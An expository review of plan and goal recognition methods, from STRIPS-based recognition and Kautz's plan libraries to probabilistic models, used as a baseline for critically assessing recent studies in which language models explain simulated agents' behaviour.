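# Plan recognition and goal recognition as baselines for explaining agent behaviour

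## What are plan recognition and goal recognition?

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from some of its actions. Plan recognition means inferring both the goal and the plan behind the actions, including steps that nobody saw and steps still to come. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, a video-game character or a computer program. Computer scientists have worked on both tasks since the 1970s, often to make software more helpful. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) describes an early system that monitored the commands people typed on a VAX computer. If someone copied a file and then deleted the original, the system pointed out that a single rename command would do.

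More recently, researchers have given large language models a readable record of what an agent did and asked them to explain why. This task is close to plan and goal recognition, so the older algorithms are an obvious baseline for the language models.

### An example with eleven rooms

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, illustrate the inference with a map of an eleven-room building. An agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. An observer sees it move from A to B and, some time later, from F to G. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent takes a shortest route to its goal. No shortest route from A to C includes both moves, so the observer can rule out C. Rooms I and K each have a shortest route that includes both moves in the right order, so both remain possible.

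Ruling out C depends on assuming that the agent takes a shortest route, because an agent that wanders could pass through F and G and then turn back towards C. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) states a looser condition, under which a goal remains possible if at least one plan for it fits the observations. C meets this condition if the agent can walk back from G.

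### Facts, actions and plans

A recogniser, meaning any algorithm that does goal recognition or plan recognition, usually needs a model of the environment. Most recognisers use a format known as STRIPS, which forms part of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In STRIPS a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as at(A) for "the agent is in room A". An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and two lists of effects: the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. It also has a cost. The first move on the map looks like this:

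- **Action:** move(A, B)
- **Preconditions:** at(A)
- **Adds:** at(B)
- **Deletes:** at(A)
- **Cost:** 1

A program computes the next state by removing the deleted facts from the current state and adding the new ones. A goal is a set of facts that the agent wants to make true. It can be a single fact, such as at(K). *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to be in a certain square and holding a ball. Any state containing those two facts achieves the goal, whatever else is true in it.

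A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal. Each action's preconditions must be true when it is executed. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less. When every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest ones.

Many agents follow a policy rather than a plan in this sense. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and it is often a neural network. A recogniser can still treat such an agent's actions as if they came from a plan, but that assumption can be wrong.

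### The recognition problem

An ordinary planning problem has a domain (the facts and actions), an initial state and one goal. Ramírez and Geffner replaced the single goal with a list of candidate goals and added a sequence of observed actions. In symbols, a goal recognition problem is a tuple

$$\langle D, I, \mathcal{G}, O \rangle$$

where $D$ is the domain, $I$ the initial state, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of candidate goals and $O$ the observations. For the map, $I$ is {at(A)}, $\mathcal{G}$ holds at(C), at(I) and at(K), and $O$ is move(A, B) followed by move(F, G). An environment is a known environment if the recogniser has $D$, that is, if it has the states, the actions and what each action does. This formulation has lasted: *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still adopts it. The usual version also stipulates that the true goal is somewhere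 on the list, as *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) does explicitly. Outside a benchmark nobody can guarantee that.

Ramírez and Geffner say a plan fits the observations if it contains all the observed actions in the same order, with any number of other actions in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a fits the observations b, d, a but not b, d, c, because c comes before d in the plan. The solution to the problem is the set of candidate goals that have at least one optimal plan fitting the observations $O$.

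The observations need not be the first few actions of the plan, and they can have gaps anywhere. The two moves on the map have a gap between them, since an agent that has just entered B cannot make its next move out of F. Someone who took the two moves for a prefix (an unbroken record from the start) would have to call the record impossible. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the plan is observed as a percentage. If the full plan has $m$ actions and the recogniser receives $k$ of them, the observability is $100 \cdot k/m$. The word has a second meaning elsewhere in AI, which *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) flags as a regular source of confusion. In that sense, a poker hand is partially observable because each view of the table hides some cards, even if the player never looks away. Here observability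 always means the share of the agent's actions that the recogniser sees.

How much does a partial record settle? Ramírez and Geffner took planning problems with a hidden goal, computed an optimal plan, kept a random share of its actions and counted the candidate goals that survived. The averages for their exact method were:

| Task | Candidate goals | 10% seen | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen | 100% seen |
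|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling a word with blocks | 20.3 | 10.3 | 3.71 | 2.08 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Walking through a map | 11.3 | 2.03 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Walking, with keys to collect | 6.5 | 2.01 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Delivering packages | 10.0 | 2.45 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.0 |

Blocks are the hardest case because many words share letters, so the first moves towards one word are also moves towards several others. Some ambiguity remains even when the recogniser gets the whole plan, because a shortest walk to one room can also be the first part of a shortest walk to a room beyond it, and the record doesn't show that the agent has finished.

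A recogniser of this kind filters. It keeps a goal or discards it, and it has no view on whether I is likelier than K. Other recognisers return a posterior, the probability of each candidate goal after taking the observations into account. They get it from Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(O)}$$

$P(O \mid G)$ is the probability of seeing these actions from an agent that wants $G$, and recognisers differ mainly in how they estimate it. The prior, $P(G)$, is the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the agent act. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, virtually every recogniser in their survey gives all goals the same prior.

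### Two names and a short history

The names of the two tasks are used inconsistently. *Plan Recognition as Planning* is about recognising goals, as Masters and Vered point out, and several later papers use the two terms interchangeably. In *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, Freedman and Zilberstein (2019) distinguish the tasks by the question each one answers, which is "what is the agent doing overall?" for plan recognition and "why is the agent doing this?" for goal recognition. Anyone who has identified the plan also knows the goal, but knowing the goal may not be enough to identify the plan. For example, if two equally short routes lead to K, an observer who knows that the agent wants to reach K still can't tell which route it will take.

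Work on the problem began partly in psychology. In *The plan recognition problem*, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) presented BELIEVER, a theory of how people understand the actions of others, implemented as a computer system. They had first run experiments in which, as Blaylock recounts, volunteers received a description of someone's actions bit by bit and occasionally summarised what the person was trying to do. The volunteers gave a single guess even when the evidence was ambiguous, sometimes a vague one such as "John is getting something to eat", and replaced it when later actions contradicted it. Most later recognisers instead keep a list of hypotheses and shorten it as evidence comes in.

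Henry Kautz and James Allen framed plan recognition as a problem of logic in 1986, and Kautz's *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* (1987) gave the first formal account of it. His system reasoned over a plan library, a store of the plans an agent might follow. For two decades most recognisers relied on handwritten libraries, but in 1995 Neal Lesh and Oren Etzioni built a recogniser that worked from a model of the available actions instead.

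The larger change came in 2009, when Ramírez and Geffner described plan recognition as "planning in reverse" and used existing planning programs to do it. Psychologists working with Chris Baker published a similar idea that year, called inverse planning, which infers a person's goal from how well planning for each possible goal would predict what the person did. Masters and Vered say these two groups and a third reached the approach independently, but Meneguzzi and Pereira write that Ramírez and Geffner borrowed it from Baker. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 paper does not cite Baker, which is weak evidence that they reached it independently.

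### How to score a recogniser

On a benchmark the researchers know the true goal of every problem. Gusmão and colleagues report the usual measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of problems in which the true goal is among the goals that the recogniser ranks top.
- **Spread** is the number of goals that it ranks top, on average.
- **Precision** gives each problem a score of 1 divided by the number of top-ranked goals if the true goal is among them, and 0 if it is not. The result is the average over all problems.
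- **Time** is how long the recogniser takes per problem.

A recogniser can score 100% on accuracy by returning the entire candidate list every time, because the list always includes the true goal. On the room map, it would always answer "C, I or K". Its spread of 3 and precision of one third would show that it hadn't narrowed down the candidates.

*Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition* (2024) interprets precision as the chance of picking the true goal at random from the returned set. Precision is not enough on its own either. With 20 candidate goals, a recogniser that returns all of them has a precision of 5%, and one that returns a single goal at random also has a precision of 5% on average, but the first has an accuracy of 100% and the second about 5%. A good recogniser can also have low precision. "I or K" is the best possible answer on the map, and its precision is only one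 half.

Papers also compute precision differently. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) pools the returned goals across all problems and reports the share that are correct. Suppose a recogniser returns only the true goal for one problem, and four goals, one of them true, for another. Averaging per problem gives 62.5%, while pooling gives two correct goals out of five, or 40%. A reader comparing two papers has to check which figure each one reports. Comparing running times takes the same care, because some methods do most of their computation before the first observation arrives. The path-signature paper therefore reports preparation and inference times separately, along with the number of planner calls each method makes.

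### Baselines, readable states and explanations

An accuracy of 70% is impressive with 20 candidate goals but much less so with two. Researchers therefore judge a new method by comparing it with a simpler or older one, called a baseline, on the same problems. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) measures the share of a new method's gain over a trivial predictor that a simple baseline recovers. If the trivial predictor scores 20, the new method 80 and the baseline 65, the baseline has recovered 45 of the 60 points, or three quarters. Across the prediction tasks in that paper, simple baselines recovered much of the reported gain from deep learning methods.

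Baselines for language-model explanations have so far tended to be other language-model methods. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to explain agents in several simulated environments, including a rescue scene where an engineer clears rubble and a medic heals victims. They compared their method with the same language models given a different record of the agent's behaviour, or none. This comparison fairly tests whether their way of summarising behaviour helps a language model, but it cannot show whether the language model finds anything a plan or goal recogniser would miss.

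A recogniser could in principle work on the same scene because the states, like STRIPS facts, are interpretable. They consist of features with a plain meaning, such as "room 2 is unexplored". Camera pixels or a neural network's activations may carry the same information, but nobody can read it from them. The recogniser would also need a model of what each action does and a list of candidate goals.

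A good explanation is harder to define than a correct goal. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often treat as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the behaviour. One of the engineers in the rescue scene follows a fixed walking pattern and ignores rubble and victims. If it happens to walk towards an unexplored room, "It wants to explore" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

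Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the system and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users also proves little about faithfulness. They imagine a tool that supposedly highlights the words behind a model's answer, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models has put too much emphasis on plausibility.

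Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this approach and also requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. Some explanation methods produce the same output even after researchers randomise the model's weights, so their output does not describe the model.

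## How do language models explain an agent from readable states?

Zhang and colleagues place a decision tree between the agent and the language model. They train the tree to imitate the agent, then find the decision path, which is the chain of yes-or-no tests in the tree that led to a particular action. They write those tests out in English and ask a language model to explain the action from them. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, so it can explain a neural network or a simple script, as long as the states are interpretable.

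The method goes back to *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a short exploratory paper. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) followed two months later and already contained the main accuracy figures of the 2025 paper.

### The search-and-rescue world

Most of the testing took place in the rescue scene with the engineer and the medic. It has 20 rooms in a four-by-five grid. On each turn, an agent either moves to an adjacent room or does its job. The engineer removes rubble, and the medic rescues a victim. Some victims lie under rubble, so the medic cannot find them until the engineer clears it. Each agent sees only the room it is in, but the two share everything they discover. The state records where both agents are, which rooms they have explored, and where they have found rubble and victims.

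The researchers wrote three behaviours for the agents:

- **Search:** explore every room before removing any rubble or rescuing anyone.
- **Rescue:** remove rubble and rescue victims as soon as they turn up.
- **Fixed:** walk in a set pattern and ignore everything else.

The agents were scripts because a script shows the true reason for each action, so a grader can mark an explanation right or wrong. But this means the accuracy figures below come from agents far simpler than the neural networks the method is meant for.

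### From a policy to a prompt

The simplest way to build the tree would be to record the agent and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree will sometimes choose wrongly, and a wrong choice can lead to a state that the agent never visited, where the tree has nothing to go on. DAgger, an imitation algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with this in rounds. The tree acts, the original policy supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached, and the tree trains again on the enlarged data. The aim is the tree

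$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s^*, a^* \sim \pi^*}\left[\mathcal{L}(s^*, a^*, \pi)\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $\Pi$ is the set of allowed trees and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for departing from the agent's action $a^*$ in state $s^*$.

Zhang and colleagues' method needs more from the agent than they suggest when they describe it as working only from observed states and actions. DAgger has to query the agent in whatever states the tree reaches, and even the simpler training in the first 2023 version used many runs of the same agent. A goal recogniser usually works from part of a single run.

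Over 5,000 episodes, the tree matched the Search engineer's action 83% of the time, the Search medic's 88%, the Rescue medic's 87%, the Rescue engineer's 96% and both Fixed agents' 100%. In two other test environments, the match rate was 78% for a version of Pacman and 75% for BabyAI, a small grid where an agent walks to a red ball. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree, so about one in six of the Search engineer's actions would go unexplained.

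A tree can also choose the same action as the policy for a different reason, since it can skip a feature that the policy relies on if another feature predicts the same choice. Zhang and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees an explanation will match the agent's real decision process, and they argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

Once the tree exists, a program can extract a decision path by starting at the root, answering each test for the current state and recording the tests until it reaches an action. A template then turns each test into a sentence. In one worked example, an engineer moves east to room (1, 2), and the path contains 32 tests. All but three of the resulting sentences state that something is absent, such as "engineer is not in room (1, 1)". Two of the other three state that rooms (3, 4) and (2, 2) contain rubble. After reading this list, a human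 expert wrote that the engineer seemed to be looking for rubble and was probably heading for (2, 2).

The language model has to do the same with a new path. Its prompt contains a description of the environment, a note on how to read the path, three worked examples (one from each behaviour), and the path and action to explain. The description also corrects some of the models' recurring errors. GPT-4 tended to treat rubble as an obstacle, which it isn't in this environment, and reversed north and south.

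The path's omissions matter as much as its contents. A Search agent's path consists largely of tests for whether rooms have been explored, and it leaves out rubble that is in plain view. In an example from the first version, GPT-4 said that a medic was moving towards an unexplored room. The user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 replied that the victim's absence suggested the medic was not taking victims into account, unless the observation had failed to capture the victim. This was a fair reading of the tree, but it is true of the agent only if the tree left the victim out because the agent was ignoring victims.

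### How often the explanations were right

An expert graded GPT-4's explanations by hand on strategy, category and goal. Strategy is the agent's overall behaviour, such as searching. Category is the kind of thing the agent is heading for, which can be rubble, a victim or an unexplored room. Goal is the specific place the agent is heading for, and is the closest of the three to what a goal recogniser returns.

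The researchers compared three prompts. The path prompt contains the decision path. The state-action prompt replaces it with a sample of states and the actions the agent took in them. The bare prompt has only the current observation and action. They also sorted situations into three kinds. In a long-term situation, the agent is still some way from its goal, and in a short-term one, it reaches its goal with the current action. In an ambiguous one, Search and Rescue would both produce the current action but different next actions.

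Each cell below gives the percentage correct for strategy, category and goal, from 20 explanations:

| Behaviour and situation | Path prompt | State-action prompt | Bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, long-term | 70 / 75 / 75 | 75 / 80 / 75 | 25 / 25 / 25 |
| Rescue, short-term | 100 / 100 / 100 | 75 / 75 / 75 | 90 / 95 / 95 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90 / 85 / 85 | 60 / 75 / 75 | 70 / 75 / 75 |
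| Search, long-term | 90 / 75 / 25 | 40 / 5 / 5 | 20 / 30 / 15 |
| Search, short-term | 100 / 100 / 70 | 70 / 95 / 95 | 40 / 90 / 90 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 / 80 / 35 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 0 |
| Fixed (strategy only) | 80 | 5 | 0 |

With 20 explanations per cell, a five-point gap is a difference of one explanation, so the state-action prompt's small lead on long-term Rescue means little. The gap in the ambiguous Search row is more meaningful, because the path prompt's explanations identified the strategy 18 times out of 20 and those from the other two prompts never did.

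Zhang and colleagues suggest that because the task description is about rescuing people, GPT-4 explained the agent as a rescuer by default, unless something in the prompt strongly suggested otherwise. The Fixed row fits this account, since GPT-4 kept attributing rescue motives to an agent that was walking up and down. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, similarly report that language models' existing beliefs about optimal behaviour interfered with understanding what an agent was doing.

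In a small follow-up study in *Understanding Your Agent*, ten participants could chat with the language model about its explanations. They also often expected the agent to rescue first, and found the chat helpful mainly when the agent surprised them by searching.

With the bare prompt, though, GPT-4's score of zero on ambiguous Search states is very weak evidence about its reasoning. The researchers chose those states because the observation and action fit both behaviours. The prompt contained nothing to distinguish them, so a better language model might have hedged but could not have identified the strategy. The right answer was "either", which a recogniser that returns a posterior can give. GPT-4's 70% on ambiguous Rescue states came from the same guess, which happened to be correct there. Averaged over the two behaviours, the bare prompt got the strategy right 35% of the time, compared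 with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The state-action prompt is a fairer comparison, because its sample of past behaviour could in principle reveal a searcher, but it also had disadvantages. The path was written in English sentences, while both other prompts used rows of ones and zeros, such as [1, 0, 1, 0, 0] for an explored room with rubble in it. A single state written out in full would have taken about 1,200 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes), against 440 in the compact form. Context windows were small, and in the first version only five state-action examples fitted. The path prompt for this environment also included a warning that the agent might not be acting optimally, which might have corrected a default assumption that the agent was rescuing sensibly. The other two prompts, as printed in the 2025 paper's appendix, contain no such warning. The large gap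 therefore shows that the decision path, English wording and warning together worked much better than the alternatives, but it doesn't isolate the decision path as the cause.

With the path prompt, GPT-4 was also much better at identifying an agent's strategy than its destination. When a searching agent still had some way to go, GPT-4 named the right room a quarter of the time. The path showed that unexplored rooms mattered to the agent's decision, but rarely which room it was heading for. On short-term Search, the path prompt led to the right room 70% of the time, behind 95% for the state-action prompt and 90% for the bare prompt. These figures, from Zhang and colleagues' own table, contradict their statement that their method was the most accurate everywhere except on long-term Rescue.

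### Predicting the next action

An explanation that identifies the agent's goal should help predict its next action. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4 its own explanation and asked what the agent would do next. On ambiguous Search states, GPT-4 predicted the right action 90% of the time with explanations from the path prompt, compared with 5% for the state-action prompt and 30% for the bare prompt. On long-term Search states, its accuracy was 95%, 60% and 65%, respectively.

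The order reversed on short-term Rescue states, where the path prompt scored 40%, the state-action prompt 75% and the bare prompt 65%. The path covers only the tests that led to the current action. If that action completes the task, for example by clearing the rubble in the room, the path gives little information about what comes next. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current observation to the path prompt; the other two prompts already include it.

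For the Fixed agents, the prompt that produced better predictions produced worse explanations. With the state-action prompt, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the agents' next actions but never gave the right reason. It identified that the agent moved north and south, and inferred that an agent in the northernmost row can't go further north, but it did not identify that the agent was simply following a pattern. With the path prompt, it identified the strategy 80% of the time but predicted only 40% of the actions. Scoring these explanations by prediction alone would therefore rank the state-action prompt higher.

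### Invented facts and automatic rankings

GPT-4 also hallucinated less often with the path prompt, meaning that fewer of its explanations contained a false statement presented as fact. *Understanding Your Agent* reports that the rate for Fixed agents was 5% with the path prompt, 57% with the state-action prompt and 30% with the bare prompt. The bare prompt led to fewer hallucinations than the state-action prompt even though it gave less information about the agent. The researchers found that GPT-4 was more cautious when it had no record of behaviour to interpret. Hallucination rates had no significant correlation with how well GPT-4 predicted actions.

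To evaluate more explanations than one expert could grade, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank explanations for 100 samples per setting and gave it the true explanation for reference. The explanations came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling in all three environments. Those produced with the path prompt usually ranked first. However, for GPT-4 on Pacman, the bare prompt ranked best for correctness in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for the path prompt. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the rankings.

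### The 29-person study

The 2025 paper also tested whether the explanations help people. Twenty-nine participants, mostly university students, watched an agent move around the grid and predicted its next action, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanations came from the path prompt, the state-action prompt, a template that listed the tests in the decision path, or a human expert.

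Participants predicted significantly better with explanations from the path prompt than with those from the state-action prompt, with the template or with no explanation. The main text gives an odds ratio of 14.15 for the comparison with the state-action prompt, which would raise an even chance of being right to about 93%. The appendix instead assigns 14.15 to the comparison with no explanation and gives 18.14 for the state-action prompt. In both versions, the path prompt's advantage over the state-action prompt is larger than its advantage over no explanation. This suggests that people predicted worse with state-action explanations than with none, but the numbers come from separate regressions and can't confirm it.

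We learn the most about the language model from the comparison with the template. Both explanations use the same decision path, so the difference comes from the language model selecting the few tests that matter and interpreting them.

How well people predicted did not differ significantly between path-prompt explanations and human explanations. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that their method performs on par with human experts, but the data are too limited to support that claim. The two kinds of explanation led to different outcomes in only 16 paired cases, so even a 12–4 split in favour of the human explanations would not have been significant at the usual threshold.

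Participants also compared pairs of explanations and chose the more helpful one. They preferred the path prompt to the template and the human expert to the path prompt, but had no significant preference between the path prompt and the state-action prompt. Some said in interviews that they had liked a state-action explanation even though they noticed it wasn't faithful to the agent's strategy, because it would have been plausible for some other agent.

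The earlier studies had different results. In the first version, 32 participants preferred the language model's explanations to the template and did not prefer the human ones. In *Understanding Your Agent*, 40 participants, who gave 1,106 answers, preferred explanations from the path prompt to those from the state-action prompt, and again did not prefer the human expert's. The 2025 study reversed both of those results, so people's preferences are an unreliable basis for ranking these methods.

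Participants in the 2025 study also could not tell when an explanation was false. The hallucinations they reported had no significant relationship with the actual ones. Actual hallucinations did not significantly lower their prediction accuracy and rarely affected their preferences.

### Explaining a whole policy

While a decision path explains one action, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, use a language model to describe the agent's behaviour as a whole. Their system, SySLLM, runs the agent for multiple episodes, and a rule-based program captions every observation and action. GPT-4 Turbo then summarises a record of the captions and rewards. If the record is too long for the model, SySLLM splits it, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. It generates several candidate summaries, represents each as a vector and ranks them by distance from the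 average vector. It keeps one from the middle of the ranking, as a compromise between the general and the specific.

Admoni and colleagues tested nine agents in six environments. Most of the environments were small grids with keys, doors or lava, and one was Crafter, a two-dimensional world inspired by Minecraft. Experts watched two-minute videos of eight of the agents and wrote their own summaries, which the researchers compared with SySLLM's claim by claim. On average, SySLLM covered 84% of what the experts had said, and 84% of its own claims matched their judgement, counting partial matches as half. Results varied by agent, with coverage of 69% for one that was supposed to find a key and unlock a door.

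The experts judged what they could see in a video, which limits what their agreement can show. One Crafter agent chose its actions at random. SySLLM's summary described its behaviour well but missed the randomness that explained it. The summary attributed to the agent "a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures", as if it had been trying to craft tools and failing. Experts still agreed with 93% of the summary's claims, the highest figure for any of the eight agents they assessed.

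Admoni and colleagues then showed 192 people SySLLM's summaries alongside those of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an established method that selects video clips of important and varied moments in an agent's behaviour. Of the participants, 75.5% preferred the text. But when they had to pick which of three short videos showed the agent a summary described, neither format helped significantly more than the other. This reverses the pattern in the 29-person study, where people predicted better with one kind of explanation but did not prefer it.

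### Giving the language model a smaller job

Other recent systems leave more of the explaining to conventional software. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five GPT-4.1 agents to answer questions about a controller that keeps water tanks at their target levels. One agent chooses a tool for each question. The tools can estimate which measurements drove an action, split the expected reward into parts or simulate what would have happened under a different action. Another agent puts the results into words, and the remaining three write, check and debug code for questions that need it.

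GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its prompt included a few labelled examples. That score measures whether it understood the question. Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations only by discussing a few examples. The system also uses the policy network, a simulator and the reward code. The reward code specifies what the agent was trained to achieve, which is most of what a recogniser tries to infer.

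In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to translate a user's question into a database query. A clustering algorithm then finds the conditions under which the agent usually takes an action, and a template states them in the form "speed is low AND distance is high". When the researchers tried having language models write this text, the models dropped some of the information.

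Such stiff explanations are useful because a computer can execute them. Terra and colleagues convert each one into rules, compare the rules' choices with the agent's recorded actions, and run the rules in the environment. An explanation that gets the agent's behaviour wrong will fail these checks, however convincing people find it. Like a decision tree, though, the rules can match the behaviour without capturing the reasons for it.

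### Old models and what has changed since

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling were all available by the end of 2023. The expert-graded figures in the 2025 paper are identical to those in *Understanding Your Agent*, though two of the behaviours have been renamed. These figures reflect GPT-4 as it was three years ago, and current models may do much better.

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, show that the quality of explanations can depend heavily on the choice of model. They asked seven language models to explain an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, and graded each explanation for soundness from 0 to 2. A sound explanation gets the physics right and correctly connects the action to the agent's objective. With the same basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.48 and GPT-4o averaged 1.05.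 OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored a perfect 2.00. GPT-4o's average rose to 1.84 when it repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own explanations.

A perfect score here is less impressive than it sounds, because the test used only 15 states per environment and the prompt stated the agent's objective. The prompt also listed how much each feature had influenced the action, and a separate fidelity score checked whether the explanation mentioned the most influential features. The language model had to connect facts it was given, not infer an unknown goal from behaviour. The ambiguous Search states would remain ambiguous even with a better model.

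### What the explainers were compared with

| Explainer | Language model's role | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Explains one action from a decision path | State-action pairs, no record of behaviour, a template, a human expert |
| Admoni and colleagues | Summarises many episodes | Highlight videos, experts' summaries |
| Kim and colleagues | Chooses tools and explains their output | Other GPT models, the same system without its debugger |
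| Terra and colleagues | Interprets the question | Autonomous Policy Explanation, an older template method |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Explains one action from feature weights | Step-by-step prompting |

None of these baselines is a goal or plan recogniser.

Some evaluations measure whether an explanation correctly identifies the agent's goal. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) presents AXIS, which has a language model query a simulator about what would have happened under different conditions. The evaluation scores goal accuracy separately from preference and correctness, and the scores can differ widely. With one model in one scenario, AXIS averaged 3.67 for correctness but zero for goal accuracy. The best combinations of model and scenario reached 5.00 for correctness.

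*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests whether a language model understands the agent's environment. A model checker, a program that computes exact properties of a system, supplies the correct answers to questions such as whether an action is safe or optimal. A language model that gets these wrong should not be trusted to explain why an agent chose the action. Getting them right is not enough to explain the choice, though, because a Search agent walks past rubble whether or not doing so is optimal.

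## How does a recogniser use a library of known plans?

Most early recognisers relied on plan libraries, which are usually hierarchies. A library lists the tasks an agent might carry out and breaks each one into smaller tasks, down to actions that an observer can see. A task can have several methods, or ways of doing it. The agent needs only one method per task, but must complete every step of that method. The tasks at the top of the library are the candidate goals.

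### An example from the kitchen

Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, uses a tiny cookbook. Slightly simplified, it contains four dishes:

- **Spaghetti marinara:** make spaghetti, make marinara sauce, boil the noodles.
- **Spaghetti pesto:** make spaghetti, make pesto, boil the noodles.
- **Fettuccine Alfredo:** make fettuccine, make Alfredo sauce, boil the noodles.
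- **Chicken marinara:** make marinara sauce, plus steps that the example leaves out.

Suppose an observer learns only that a cook made noodles and a sauce. In this cookbook, noodles belong only to the three pasta dishes, while a sauce could belong to a pasta dish or to chicken marinara. The cook might be making one pasta dish or two dishes at once. The recogniser selects the explanation with the fewest top-level tasks, which is a single pasta dish. It can't identify which pasta dish it is, but it can predict that the cook will boil the noodles, because all three include that step.

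More specific observations narrow the candidates to one plan. An agent seen making spaghetti could be preparing spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto, and an agent seen making marinara sauce could be preparing spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. If the recogniser sees the same agent make both, spaghetti marinara is the only single plan that explains both observations.

### What the fewest tasks can prove

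This way of reasoning comes from the account that Kautz and Allen published in 1986. A library alone doesn't justify it. The cookbook specifies that spaghetti marinara requires marinara sauce, but not that everyone who makes marinara sauce is cooking a listed dish. Kautz therefore adds four assumptions:

- Every observed action is a top-level task or part of one in the library.
- The library lists every variety of each task, so a sauce that is neither pesto nor Alfredo must be marinara.
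- Two kinds of task never overlap unless the library contains a task that is both.
- The agent is pursuing as few top-level tasks as the observations allow.

Together, the first three mean that the library is complete. To apply the last one, the recogniser tries to explain everything with one top-level task, then with two if that leads to a contradiction, and so on. Let $\mathcal{E}_n$ be the set of explanations that cover the observations with $n$ top-level tasks, and let $n^*$ be the smallest $n$ for which there is such an explanation. A statement $\varphi$ then follows if it holds in all of the smallest explanations:

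$$\text{conclude } \varphi \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every } E \in \mathcal{E}_{n^*}$$

Kautz also applies this to file commands. A user copies foo to bar, copies jack to sprat, and deletes foo. The library has plans for renaming a file (copy it, then delete the original) and modifying one (make a backup, edit the original, delete the backup). Neither plan includes two copy commands, so the user must be carrying out at least two plans. Deleting foo completes a renaming, since someone modifying foo would have deleted the backup instead. The user could be renaming or modifying jack, so the recogniser keeps both possibilities.

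When several explanations tie, the theory implies only that one of them is true. If someone gets a gun, and the library's only tasks with that step are hunting and robbing a bank, it implies that the person is doing one or the other, but not which is likelier. If the person then goes to a bank, robbery explains both actions with one task, while the innocent explanation needs two, hunting and cashing a cheque. So the theory implies that the person is robbing the bank, unless the observer already knows otherwise.

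### Adding probabilities

Counting tasks ignores how common each task is. Suppose that on a given day someone has a 1 in 100 chance of going hunting, a 1 in 10 chance of cashing a cheque and a 1 in 100,000 chance of robbing a bank. If hunting and cashing a cheque are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the chance of the robbery. Kautz acknowledges that handling such differences is a major strength of the probabilistic approach.

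The program in Charniak and Goldman's *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991) uses a knowledge base to construct a Bayesian network, a graph of possible facts and the probabilities that connect them, and then finds the most probable plans. When all tasks are equally likely, it still ranks explanations with fewer tasks higher, because each additional task multiplies the explanation's probability by another number below one.

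Carroll and Charniak (1991), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition*, define the prior probability of a supermarket trip as its share of all the plans needed to explain a large collection of stories. This makes sense for their program, which understands stories, but it would probably overestimate how often real people with guns rob banks.

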